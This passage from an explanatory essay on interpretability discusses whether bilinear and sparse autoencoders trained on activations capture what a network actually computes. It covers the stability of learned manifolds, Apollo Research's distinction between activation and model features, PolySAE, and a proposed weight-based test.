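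The stable part is therefore a space of quadratic functions, which reflects the statistics of the activations. The circle or hyperbola of a particular latent is less certain, and this affects the pictures because each one shows the eigenvectors of a single latent. To show that the circle for years is not just one possible way to divide up the space, researchers would have to find nearly the same three dimensions in several runs and under more than one prior.

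Bhalla and colleagues make the related point that two linear SAE dictionaries can disagree because they divide the same manifold into different pieces. Dooms and colleagues suggest asking which decomposition is most interpretable instead of which is true. But some of the disagreement may simply come from short training. The autoencoders in the comparison trained for only about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and Pearce and colleagues found that SAE features kept changing after the reconstruction error had nearly levelled off.

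### Structure that the network may not use

The autoencoder's weights exactly describe the autoencoder, not the network under study. A post from Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Its first example is a network that treats its two inputs as independent, although they always lie on a complicated curve. Someone studying the activations would find the curve and might think it important.

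For example, suppose all inputs lie on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 and the network computes x₁ + 2x₂. A bilinear autoencoder can represent the circle perfectly, but the network never squares anything. The autoencoder also gives the same latents for x and −x, while the network's output changes sign, so the latents can't represent what the network computes. Decomposing a bilinear layer differs mainly in that the interaction matrix is part of the network's own computation.

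Interventions can show whether a model uses a shape found in its activations. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses at least some manifolds, but the researchers found these using examples of known concepts, not a bilinear autoencoder. Dooms and colleagues leave it to future work to remove their latents and measure the effect. They hope that knowing a manifold's geometry will make it possible to edit activations while keeping them on the manifold.

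*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) puts the products in the decoder instead of the encoder. The encoder is linear, so each feature is still a direction, but the decoder adds terms for pairs and triples of active features. For example, when the features for "star" and "coffee" are both active, the decoder can add a separate direction for Starbucks. Across four language models, this improved the average F1 score of probes by about 8%, with similar reconstruction error. Steering along the learned interaction directions also moved the models' outputs towards the combined meaning, a kind of evidence that bilinear autoencoders still lack. But PolySAE, too, learns from activations, so its products need not be ones that the network computes.

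A bilinear network would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train a bilinear autoencoder on the inputs to one of the network's layers, then compare the autoencoder's latents with the layer's interaction matrices. Both are symmetric matrices of the same size, so the comparison needs only the weights. If the layer's matrices lay mostly outside the space that the autoencoder keeps, good reconstruction would be a poor guide to what the layer computes.
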